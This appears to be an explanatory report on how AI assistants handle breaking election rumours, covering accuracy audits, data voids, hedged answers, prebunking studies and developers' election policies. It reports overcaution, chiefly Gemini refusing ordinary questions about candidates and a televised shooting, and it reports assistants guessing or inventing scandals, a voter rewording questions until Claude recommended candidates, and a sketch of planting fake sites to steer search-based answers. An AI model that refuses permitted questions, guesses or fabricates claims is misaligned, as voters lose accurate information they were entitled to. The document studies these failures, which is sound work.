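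Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly (95.6%), followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%), and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model (69.0%). Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead doesn't mean much. The companies have since released newer models.

These scores are close to a best case. The answer to each question was in an article that a major news organisation had already published, and the assistants only had to pick it from five options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Their graders marked "I could not find this" as wrong, which is reasonable when a published article contains the answer.

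### When an assistant doesn't search

With web search turned off, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4 went from missing fewer than one of the 25 questions each day to missing about 12. The models still got 51% to 61% right, partly through lucky guesses and partly because new stories often involve people and disputes that already appeared in their training text.

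An assistant that skipped the search could answer the question about the withdrawal video correctly by accident, because its training text describes the candidate as running. But it would tend to miss real withdrawals for the same reason. In October 2025, it would have told an Irish voter that Jim Gavin was still campaigning after he had stopped.

### Finding the wrong page

Even with search turned on, assistants made most of their errors because they found the wrong pages or too little relevant material. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the assistant hadn't found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same subject and answered with details from that source. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate, since all three models agreed on the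 cause in only slightly more than half of the cases.

One question, in Arabic, was how many people the authorities had evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir, a flooded city in Morocco. The BBC's figure was about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000 but chose the option "10,000". Those reports may have been accurate when they came out. Political news goes out of date in the same way. An article published at six o'clock might report that a campaign hasn't commented, and it will still be online after the campaign issues a denial at seven.

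The researchers graded answers against the BBC's article, so some of the answers they marked wrong were arguably right. One question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million, but the BBC had written "about six million". The true error rate is probably a little lower than the one in the audit.

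Answering from the wrong source can be more serious in an election. During the week when the fake RTÉ bulletin circulated in Ireland, a search for news of a candidate quitting would have found plenty of accurate reporting on Gavin's withdrawal. An assistant could have summarised his reasons correctly and still left a voter believing that Catherine Connolly had quit.

All six models did worst in Hindi, where their accuracy averaged 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Even without GPT-4o mini, about 16% of the Hindi answers were wrong, compared with 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they often answered from English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but GPT-5 answered 10%, a figure it found on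 another site.

The test may exaggerate this gap. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled worse in every language. Models could still struggle with a late rumour in an Indian state election, because it would be a local story and the first careful reporting on it might be only in Hindi.

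### Data voids and planted articles

Assistants also made errors on local subjects in Scotland, which elected its parliament on 7 May 2026. *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), a study by the British think tank Demos, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each service on 27 March, Robinson reports in *The New Election Threat*. According to Local Government Lawyer, 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors, which would be 128 out of 375.

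The services gave a wrong election date, misinformed voters about whether they needed identification, and named a candidate who didn't exist. Two answers started rumours by making up scandals, one about expenses and the other about nepotism. If a voter posted such an answer online, another assistant might find the post when somebody asked whether the scandal was real.

The 34% figure is hard to apply to any one assistant. Reliability varied a lot between the services, and few people would use a companion chatbot to look up a candidate. The test also took place on a single day, almost six weeks before the vote.

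A candidate in one constituency may have a party biography, a few articles in the local press and little else online. This lack of information, called a data void, leaves an assistant very little to work from. A breaking claim creates a data void even around a famous politician, because at first the only pages that mention the claim are those spreading it.

This helps anyone who is ready to publish first. The people behind the withdrawal video could also set up ten websites with local-sounding names and put an article about the candidate's health on each. A real reporter may need an hour to reach the campaign and write a story. Until then, an assistant that searches for the withdrawal would find ten planted articles and no rebuttal, and if the video appears on the eve of the vote, that hour may be enough to mislead voters.

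*Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an article in the newsletter anchorchange, argues that news organisations widen such gaps by blocking AI companies from collecting their articles, because assistants then rely more on sites that don't block them, including sites built to influence AI answers. Its author, one of Forum AI's experts, cites the company's finding that about 15% of answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

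Those figures don't show that blocking is the cause, and an answer can cite Chinese state media without repeating anything false. The BBC audit also suggests that assistants can often answer correctly when one source is unavailable. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and Claude never cited it, yet Claude still got 90.4% of the questions right because other outlets had reported the same facts. Other coverage is much less likely to help with the bribe document. If only one local newspaper has looked into it and an assistant can't read that report, there may be no other careful account to find.

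### Many pages with one origin

Several pages that make the same claim add much less evidence if they all copied it from one place, though they can still look like confirmation. Suppose a voter thinks a candidate's reported withdrawal is as likely to be real as not, and that a news report of it is twice as likely to appear if it is real. If five reporters each checked with the campaign separately, their reports would multiply the odds by 2 five times, to 32 to 1. If all five copied the same post, they should count as one report, and the odds would be 2 to 1. An assistant that counted each copy as separate evidence would be 97% confident when it should be 67% confident.

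In 2000, when reporters confirmed that George W. Bush had been arrested in 1976, the courthouse, the state's driving records and the retired officer who had made the arrest could each support the story without relying on the others. In Buenos Aires, the second video and the forged La Nación article were no evidence that the Macri clip was real, because somebody had fabricated them too.

A well-known name doesn't guarantee that a source is independent or has checked the story. The Telegraph carried the false report about a Chinese cargo plane that several chatbots repeated in 2025. Fox News acknowledged in November 2025 that it had reported a story based on a deepfake as fact (Scottish Election Study, 2026). An assistant that judged these stories only by the outlet's reputation would have accepted them.

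An assistant can do better by looking for the earliest version of a claim and checking whether any later article names a person or record that its reporter consulted. Identical phrases or the same misspelt name suggest copying. This method can miss copying, since many sites rewrite other people's stories without crediting them.

### Questions that assume something false

Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions with false premises. They altered one detail in questions about real news and put 100 of the altered questions to each of four models. In one question, they stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at the age of 84 and asked for his birth name. The person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. The models had six options, and the correct response was to choose "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer".

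The researchers recorded whether each model's written reasoning flagged or corrected the false detail, and separately whether the model chose the right option.

| Model | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On unaltered questions, the same four models had scored between 88% and 96%.

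Gemini 3 Pro was the best at flagging false premises, but Grok 4 chose the right option more often. On at least 25 questions, Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false premise and still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 chose the right option at least 11 times without flagging anything. The researchers attribute this to Grok 4's searches, which often turned up the correct facts even when it hadn't detected the false premise.

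The scoring may also have contributed. A model could have realised that the elder Jackson had died and chosen his birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, which was among the options but counted as an error. That answer would have been useful to a person who had confused father and son, provided that the model also explained the mix-up.

When a voter asks "Why did the candidate withdraw?", flagging the premise matters more than choosing an option, because she hasn't offered any. She needs to learn that nobody has established that the candidate withdrew. Gemini 3 Pro failed to flag one false premise in five, Grok 4 about two in five, and GPT-5 nearly two in three. The facts needed to correct these questions were available, because the BBC had already reported each story correctly. Such facts may not be available two hours after a fake video appears.

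Some errors may start with the search. Suzgun and colleagues describe models taking the user's version of events as fact and then looking for material that fits it. If a user asks about a candidate's rumoured withdrawal, a search for "why did she withdraw" favours pages that discuss a withdrawal. A local report that she spoke at a rally that afternoon would be good evidence that she is still running, but it probably wouldn't contain the word "withdraw". An assistant would be more likely to find it by searching for her name and the day's date.

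Neither the altered questions nor those in the NPR test could show whether a model was too suspicious. A model that challenged every such question would have misled a voter who asked why Gavin had withdrawn.

### What curated evidence can fix

If poor sources cause most of the errors, giving models better ones should help. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models that companies have since replaced. The models tried to match PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

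From its training alone, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating 27% of the time. A version that could search the web matched it 77% of the time. When the researchers gave the ordinary version six summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, it reached 86%. Google's models did no better with web search than without it, and models designed to reason at length did only slightly better than standard ones. Across all the models, the summaries raised scores by an average of 233% on a measure that gives each of the six ratings equal weight.

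That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the summary for the claim in question was among the six 98% of the time. A model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. GPT-4o with web search had similar help, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. The study shows that models can use a finished fact-check, which is much easier than weighing evidence that nobody has assessed.

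DeVerna and colleagues list breaking news among their study's limitations. Most of the claims they tested predated the test, and they didn't examine how models perform when information is incomplete or changing quickly. They warn that results on new claims may be worse. Their database would contain no article matching an hour-old allegation.

Curated sources can still help with new claims when somebody keeps an official record. According to the newsletter anchorchange, OpenAI planned to start using information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, in autumn 2026 for ChatGPT's answers about registration, polling places and deadlines. (The newsletter's author sits on the organisation's board.) This information could help with the polling-place post if it is updated quickly. An election office's list of candidates could help with the withdrawal video, but no such database exists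 for bribes.

### Guessing when the evidence runs out

An assistant that finds nothing useful can tell the voter so, but models often give a verdict anyway. DeVerna and colleagues instructed the models they tested to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries they received were irrelevant. In the few cases where the database search had missed the right article, the models still frequently chose a rating.

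Researchers can measure how readily a model guesses by taking the questions it doesn't answer correctly and calculating how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of all the model's answers are false.

Suppose two models each get 70 questions out of 100 right. If the first answers 60% of the other 30 wrongly and declines the rest, it makes 18 mistakes and declines 12 questions. If the second answers only 10% of them wrongly, it makes three mistakes and declines 27. A model that got 95 right would make only three mistakes even at the 60% rate.

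Tests of this kind use questions with known answers, so they can't show directly how a model would treat an unverified claim. The tendency to guess probably matters more with unverified claims, because more knowledge can't help a model when nobody has the answer yet. But an assistant with web search may find articles that describe the claim as unconfirmed, which could make it guess less.

If the assistant has found nothing except the video itself, "she has withdrawn" and "the video is fake" are both guesses, although the second sounds more responsible. Test scoring can encourage both kinds of guess. When graders give "I could not find this" the same zero as a wrong answer, as they did for the BBC audit's open-ended questions, a model can only gain by guessing. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to favour the ones that guess.

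## Does a hedged answer inform voters or spread the rumour?

An assistant has to mention a claim to say that nobody has confirmed it. A voter who asks about the invented bribe letter therefore reads again that a senator may have taken money, and she may remember the accusation better than the doubt. Hedged answers are common enough to matter. Two of the six models the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested took no clear position about a fifth of the time.

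### Harm from a question or a denial

Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981), in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, showed people headlines about Bob Talbert, a man they had never heard of. One version was a statement that he was linked with the Mafia, another was a question about whether he was, a third was a denial, and a fourth was a neutral report that he had arrived in town. The statement lowered people's opinion of him the most, but the question also lowered it, and even the denial lowered it slightly compared with the neutral headline.

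Kapferer, a French scholar of rumours, notes that innuendo had an effect even when its source had little credibility. An anonymous account that posts "Did the senator take a bribe?" could therefore hurt the senator, and so could an assistant that answers "It is unclear whether the senator took a bribe."

*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) offers one explanation. People usually have a reason for asking a leading question, so listeners assume that the asker has some evidence. Readers may assume the same about an assistant that brings up an allegation unprompted. They are less likely to assume this if they raised the allegation themselves, because they know why they asked.

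The headlines about Talbert gave readers nothing else to judge him by. A voter asking about her own senator probably knows his party and some of his record, so a single doubtful sentence should affect her less. The headlines also left out who had looked into the claim and what they had found, which made them much more like hedging than like a provisional answer.

### Why a denial doesn't undo the damage

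People can accept that a claim was wrong and still rely on it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read that a warehouse has burned down and that it contained badly stored flammable chemicals. Some then learn that there were no chemicals. They can correctly recall this when asked about it directly, but may still blame the chemicals when asked what caused the fire. They are less likely to do so if the correction offers another cause, such as arson.

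*Displacing misinformation about events* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2021) adapted this experiment to breaking political news. In October 2012, 1,000 Americans read short dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional state senator in Alaska who had suddenly resigned. One group read only about the resignation. A second group also read a suggestion that he had resigned because of a bribery investigation. A third read the suggestion and then his denial, backed by a letter from prosecutors saying he was not under investigation. The last group read all of this and then learned that he was leaving to run a university.

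The table compares the last three groups with the people who knew only that he had resigned.

| What people read | Opinion of Swensen (six-point scale) | Belief that he broke the law (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The bribery suggestion | 0.58 lower | 0.78 higher |
| The suggestion, the denial and the letter | 0.39 lower | 0.55 higher |
| All of that, plus the university job | About the same | About the same |

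The prosecutors' letter repaired only about a third of the damage, while the job explanation repaired nearly all of it. With a different weighting of the same responses, the job explanation repaired about 60% of the harm to people's opinion of Swensen and three-quarters of the rise in belief that he had broken the law. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the job may also have made him look impressive, although that doesn't explain why people thought him less corrupt. Even people who were told about the job still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" he had resigned because of an investigation.

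Nyhan and Reifler treat the remaining suspicion as a misperception. This is debatable, because nothing in the dispatches disproved the bribery, and even a corrupt senator might have a letter saying that prosecutors weren't investigating him. When a claim could be true, an assistant shouldn't try to reduce a voter's suspicion to what it was before she heard the claim.

Their result does suggest that an assistant should look for another explanation of the facts behind a rumour. If the senator's campaign accounts list a declared donation from the construction company for the same amount and date as the payment in the letter, the assistant should tell the voter. The record wouldn't prove that the senator did nothing in return, but it would give the voter another explanation for the money. Often nobody will have found such an explanation before the vote, and an assistant that made one up would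 start a second rumour.

Nyhan and Reifler draw a stricter conclusion, that journalists should avoid reporting unverified information when they can't offer another explanation. That makes sense for a newspaper whose readers haven't heard the rumour, but it's less convincing for an assistant whose user has just asked about it.

Later online experiments reproduced the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on false information after it has been corrected, but only for some of the stories tested. People sometimes relied on a false detail even when they had seen it only in the correction, which is the strongest reason to worry about naming a claim to someone who hasn't heard it. Explaining how an error came about didn't make people rely on it less. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* described research in which vague implications were harder to correct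 than plainly stated errors, but later experiments found no such difference.

### Before, with or after the claim

The effect of a correction also depends on when people see it. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false headlines. Some people saw a correct "true" or "false" label just before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it immediately afterwards. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone judged the accuracy of the same headlines without labels.

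According to MIT News, labels reduced mistakes by 25.3% when shown after a headline, 8.6% when shown alongside it, and 5.7% when shown before it. If people without labels misjudged 40 headlines in 100, people who saw labels afterwards would misjudge about 30, and the other two groups would misjudge 37 or 38.

The benefit of giving a verdict straight after a claim seems to favour assistants, because someone who asks about a claim has normally just seen it. But Brashier and colleagues tested correct verdicts, and an assistant that says "nobody knows yet" has none to give. When reporters later reach a verdict, the assistant can't send it to the person who asked. A wrong verdict might also be remembered better if given straight after the claim, although the experiment didn't test that.

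People can also forget their doubts about a claim sooner than the claim itself. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research on headlines that open with words such as "Shocking!" These words made readers sceptical at first but more inclined to believe the claim later. The researchers' explanation was that people remember a claim and forget what made them doubt it. A voter who asks an assistant about a rumour the night before voting has little time to forget the hedge, so she is at less risk than one who asks three weeks before.

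### How readers take "unverifiable" from an AI

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026). The researchers recruited 705 American adults, who each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again.

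The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Each answer had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", stay under 300 words and cite at least three sources. One version searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones. In the first experiment people used both versions, and in the second they chose one.

The table gives the average change in trust for each verdict, with the first experiment before the second.

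| Chatbot's verdict | Change for true headlines | Change for false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

People followed the chatbot when it was wrong. When it called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about as much as it would have risen if the chatbot had called it true.

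An "Unverifiable" verdict mostly had a similar but weaker effect than "False". In the first experiment, it lowered trust in true headlines by about two-thirds as much as an incorrect "False" did, so an assistant can mislead someone about a true claim without denying it. In the second experiment, however, trust in true headlines rose slightly after an "Unverifiable" verdict, and the changes after this verdict were not always statistically significant. The chatbots gave correct verdicts for at least 80% of the headlines, which left relatively few "Unverifiable" answers to measure.

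The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from thinking about a headline again. Fact-checkers or news agencies had already established whether each headline was true, so "Unverifiable" meant that the chatbot had failed to find the answer. Readers told that nobody has the answer yet might respond differently.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people saw ChatGPT's assessments of headlines. People became more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT's assessment of it was uncertain. Overall, the assessments didn't improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, which is unsurprising, since ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true ones as true.

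He and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ. The older ChatGPT could not search the web, and people saw only screenshots of its answers, so they could not ask it questions. Some of the headlines in that study were also much older. The results for "unsure" answers may conflict because of what else the answers contained. A reader who sees that a chatbot has searched and found no support has a reason to trust the claim less, while bare uncertainty may suggest that the claim has some basis. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

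The way an assistant words its doubt also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer of its errors. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but", which are closer to "There are unconfirmed reports", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. However, the medical questions had known answers, so the doubt was about the tool's reliability. With an hour-old allegation, the evidence itself is uncertain, even if the assistant has summarised it perfectly.

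Innuendo made people think worse of Talbert, while being told a headline was "Unverifiable" usually made people trust it less. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Talbert's readers knew nothing about him, so any mention of the Mafia could only hurt him. The people who used He and colleagues' chatbots had already read the headline and formed a view of it, so their trust in it could fall. A hedged answer can therefore raise suspicion in someone who hasn't heard a rumour and lower it in someone who has.

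### Warnings before people meet the claim

Researchers at Caltech and other universities have used AI for what they call prebunking, which means giving people a weakened version of a false claim, together with the facts against it, before they see the full version.

In August 2024, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written rebuttals of five false election rumours on 4,293 registered US voters (*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, 2024). They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumour, along with facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency, and asked it to write a short rebuttal. They refined the instructions using one rumour, about voter fraud, until the rebuttals needed no further changes. Then they reused those instructions for the other four rumours.

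Half of the voters read a rebuttal of the rumour and half read an unrelated article. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among voters who had not read the rebuttal, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The difference of about half a point shrank over the following week but didn't disappear.

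Describing the rumour without promoting it was the hard part. Linegar told Caltech that it took many attempts to get the model "to distill and weaken the claims without repeating them verbatim". The rebuttal had to state the claim clearly enough for readers to recognise it, but leave out what had made it persuasive.

A second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), tested rebuttals written by GPT-4o on 5,432 voters. It ran from 24 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Some voters got a rebuttal, either as an article or in conversation with a chatbot, while a control group got AI-written material on other voting topics. Relative to the control group, the rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points immediately afterwards and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after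 the election. The chatbot did about as well as the article, although too few people read the article for the experiment to detect a small difference.

The rebuttals also lowered belief in election rumours they hadn't mentioned, by almost half a point. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to misinformation. But all of those rumours were false, so the experiment can't show whether the rebuttals would also have made voters too suspicious of a true report of a problem with the count.

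The rebuttals in these warnings contained facts, while the labels that Brashier and colleagues showed beforehand read only "true" or "false". That may be why the warnings worked and the labels did so little. In an American experiment by Carey and Fogarty (2024), prebunking lowered belief in election fraud only when they left out the warning that misinformation was coming, which suggests that the facts produced the effect. Before voting begins, an assistant would probably help more by explaining where candidates file their withdrawals than by telling people to beware of fake withdrawal videos.

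The method is hard to apply to an unverified claim. Nobody can write a factual rebuttal of a letter that nobody has checked, and weakening a claim is fair only if it is false. If the bribe letter is genuine, an assistant that made it sound flimsy would mislead the voter. An assistant can still omit lurid details that add nothing to the evidence, as long as it keeps the details that make the letter credible, such as a contract number that matches the public record.

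### When the voter has already heard it

The usual reply to the worry about spreading rumours is that a person who asks about a claim has normally heard it already. The same point is an argument against assistants staying silent about elections. The reply is largely right when the person describes the claim herself. But the answer repeats the claim, and repetition tends to make statements seem truer, so the assistant has no reason to state it more often than necessary.

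A hedged answer fails for an open question such as "What is the latest on this candidate?" Some people who ask this have seen the withdrawal video and want to know about it, while others are only curious about the candidate. An assistant that lists the rumour among the day's news introduces it to the second group, who may take its inclusion as a sign that there is evidence for it.

A careful answer's overall effect on belief in a claim depends on how many of its readers have already heard the claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of the people who have heard the claim believe it, that nobody else does, and that 35% of each group believe it after reading the answer.

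| People in every 100 who had already heard the claim | Believers before the answer | Believers after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 35 |
| 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 |

If the claim is false, a hedged answer that mentions it does good when more than 70 in 100 people have already heard it and harm when fewer have. If the claim is true, the answer leaves more people correctly informed when fewer than 70 in 100 have heard it, but leads some people to drop a true belief when more have.

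Leaving a rumour out of the answer to an open-ended question is therefore not always the safe choice. Once the courthouse had confirmed in 2000 that George W. Bush had once been arrested, an assistant asked for the latest news about him should have mentioned the arrest. The case for including an anonymous scanned document that nobody has examined is much weaker.

Sometimes an assistant can help both groups without naming the rumour. "She is still on the ballot and spoke at a rally this afternoon" is useful news for someone who hasn't seen the withdrawal video, and it mostly answers someone who has. The assistant can't do this with the bribe letter, because no ordinary news about the senator would contradict it.

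Someone who asks about the bribe letter may not know that it also names the senator's brother, and an assistant that volunteers this spreads the accusation against him too. Suggested follow-up questions carry a similar risk. In a study by He and colleagues, the chatbots had to end with a question to keep people talking, and many consumer assistants do the same. "Would you like to hear about the allegations against her opponent?" is the kind of innuendo that Wegner and colleagues tested, and the voter hadn't asked about the opponent.

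Public replies reach people who didn't ask for them. When someone tags Grok under a post about the letter, she and anyone who read the post first have already seen the accusation. But if she shares a screenshot of the reply, the screenshot may be how her followers first hear of the accusation.

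## When do developers have assistants decline election questions, and what does refusal cost?

An assistant that refuses to answer doesn't repeat a rumour, so it can't make the rumour more familiar. In 2024, Google had its Gemini assistant refuse election questions by default. By the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted their assistants to help people with election questions, but none had published a rule for unverified allegations about candidates.

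### Google's restriction of Gemini

Google announced in December 2023 that it would limit the election questions Gemini answered. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reported that by March 2024 Google was introducing the limits in countries voting that year, "out of an abundance of caution".

The restriction covered far more than rumours. In a Fox News Digital test that DP Tribune republished, Gemini wouldn't answer "Tell me about Joe Biden", "Tell me about Donald Trump", or questions about how the two main parties differ and whether the southern US border was secure. Each time, it suggested trying Google Search instead.

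In July 2024, a gunman shot at Trump during a rally and wounded him. Gemini refused to discuss that too, replying that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. The shooting had happened in front of television cameras, so it was not an unverified claim. But someone who had just heard about it and asked whether it was true got the same reply she would have got about a hoax.

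Gemini's restriction stayed in place after the election. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still often declined to discuss elections and political leaders, while Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT answered the same questions, according to All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025). Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) also listed politics among the subjects Gemini avoided that month.

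Google doesn't seem to have announced an end to the restriction, but by October 2026 it no longer covered every question about a candidate. When NewsGuard asked about the fake accusation against James Talarico two weeks before the vote, Gemini answered and repeated the false claim. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), a post by a Google vice president, describes the Gemini app as a place to find polling locations, registration deadlines and results, and mentions no limits on questions about candidates.

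Google has also experimented with its search summaries. States United found that from about 2 February 2026, Google often answered election questions with a list of links instead of a summary, while spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries. Before the change, the answers averaged about 225 words, and 56% of them mentioned an official state election site. The lists contained nine words of text and never mentioned an official site, although the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

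When States United asked Google's AI why this had happened, the answer cited accuracy and making search more profitable. An AI product's explanation of a company's decision is weak evidence of the real reason. The change was also incomplete, as summaries returned on some days that February, and one repeated the accusation against Talarico in October.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI turned away from refusal in February 2025, when it published a version of its Model Spec that encouraged its models to discuss politically sensitive subjects. The Model Spec sets out how the models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" among the ways an assistant might steer people, alongside concealing relevant facts.

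Under the Model Spec, an assistant should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. On most moral questions, it should describe the main views without taking a side. Whether a senator took a bribe is a factual question, so an assistant shouldn't treat it as a matter of opinion. But this rule gives little guidance when no reliable source has examined the evidence.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) covers the midterms. By its 20 October update, ChatGPT was showing American voters information from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places, with links to official sources. Democracy Works compiles this information with election officials and monitors it for changes. ChatGPT also shows Associated Press vote counts for elections in the United States and Brazil, but only after the polls close.

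OpenAI is also previewing a tool that checks whether an image came from its own products. It could expose the bribe letter if the forger used ChatGPT to make the scan. A negative result would prove little, because forgers can use other software. The tool checks images, so it wouldn't help with the withdrawal video. Google offers a similar check in Gemini, Search and Chrome for AI-made media that carry its SynthID watermark.

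Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes how the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. That principle comes from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's January 2026 statement of how Claude should behave. When users ask about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, Claude shows a banner about TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Google also uses Democracy Works, so an error in that organisation's data could reach voters through three assistants at once.

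Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable rules for Meta AI and Grok. When NPR asked about its findings on chatbots in the week of the vote, Meta gave a general statement and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond, according to Bot Mutiny.

### What Anthropic's tests measure

Anthropic publishes more test results than other developers do on their election pages, but its tests don't cover unverified allegations either. In one test, Anthropic gave its models 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get Claude to write election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

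This test measures whether Claude helps with acceptable requests and declines harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 50%, so the test penalises needless refusals. It doesn't check whether answers are accurate, so a model could score 100% and still tell a voter that a genuine letter was forged.

Anthropic also measured how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions on topics such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates, and asked each one in three wordings. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. At those rates, Opus would answer about 48 of 600 prompts without searching, and Sonnet about 30.

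The examples Anthropic gives, such as "Who are the candidates running in the 2026 US midterm elections?", clearly require current information. A question like "Did the senator take the money?" may be less likely to trigger a search. The test also didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

Another Anthropic evaluation checks whether Claude treats opposing political views equally, and both models scored at least 95%. Developers could adapt this method to allegations by giving a model the same scanned letter and evidence about it, changing only the senator's party, and comparing the answers.

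### How refusals vary

Stanusch and colleagues tested refusals around the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They distinguish between training a model to be cautious and adding a separate filter that blocks its answer and displays a preset message. They inferred from the code of Copilot's web page that Microsoft had added such a filter in May 2024.

In a manual test of 100 queries, Gemini answered only 2%, while ChatGPT refused almost none. Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, such as a statement that no EU country makes voting compulsory, when Belgium and others do.

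How often Copilot refused to answer depended heavily on the language. The researchers asked it 100 questions twice in each of ten languages. It refused 93% of the questions about the European election in English, but only 23% in Greek. On 20 questions that differed only in which election they named, Copilot refused 45% of the queries in Dutch about the American election and 25% of those about the European one, in which Dutch users could vote.

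When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. European voting was over by then, which may explain some of the drop. Microsoft had said little about the change, and the researchers found it by chance.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the interface. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, querying them directly rather than through the consumer apps. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave information about the investigation into Hunter Biden's business dealings and concerns about Joe Biden's age, although the Gemini app had refused to identify Biden. Testing only one of these routes can therefore misrepresent what voters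 see.

Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "weak" or "divisive", among other traits. Another model scored each response, and the researchers treated the share it assigned to "other" or "unsure" as the refusal rate, which therefore includes doubtful answers as well as refusals. The rate was above 40% for every trait, but the models declined more often to say who was the weakest or most incompetent than who was the most divisive, a word they associated mainly with Trump. Refusals that vary in this way could hurt one candidate more than another, even if no rule names a candidate. The study can't show whether any developer intended this.

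The models' answers also changed during the campaign. On 3 and 24 September 2024, several models without web access abruptly changed their wording, and the researchers couldn't link these shifts to any known update. Most changes were slight. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined on 24 September to predict how people on different incomes would vote, and the next day it added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. A summer audit may therefore not describe how an assistant will respond on the eve of a vote.

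Users can often get past a refusal by rewording the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a Los Angeles voter who sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to choose. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and help voting strategically, it advised her to vote for Karen Bass for mayor. ChatGPT resisted telling a Georgia voter which candidate was the most libertarian, then suggested Brad Raffensperger once he asked it to rely on voting records. In NPR's test, four of the five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for.

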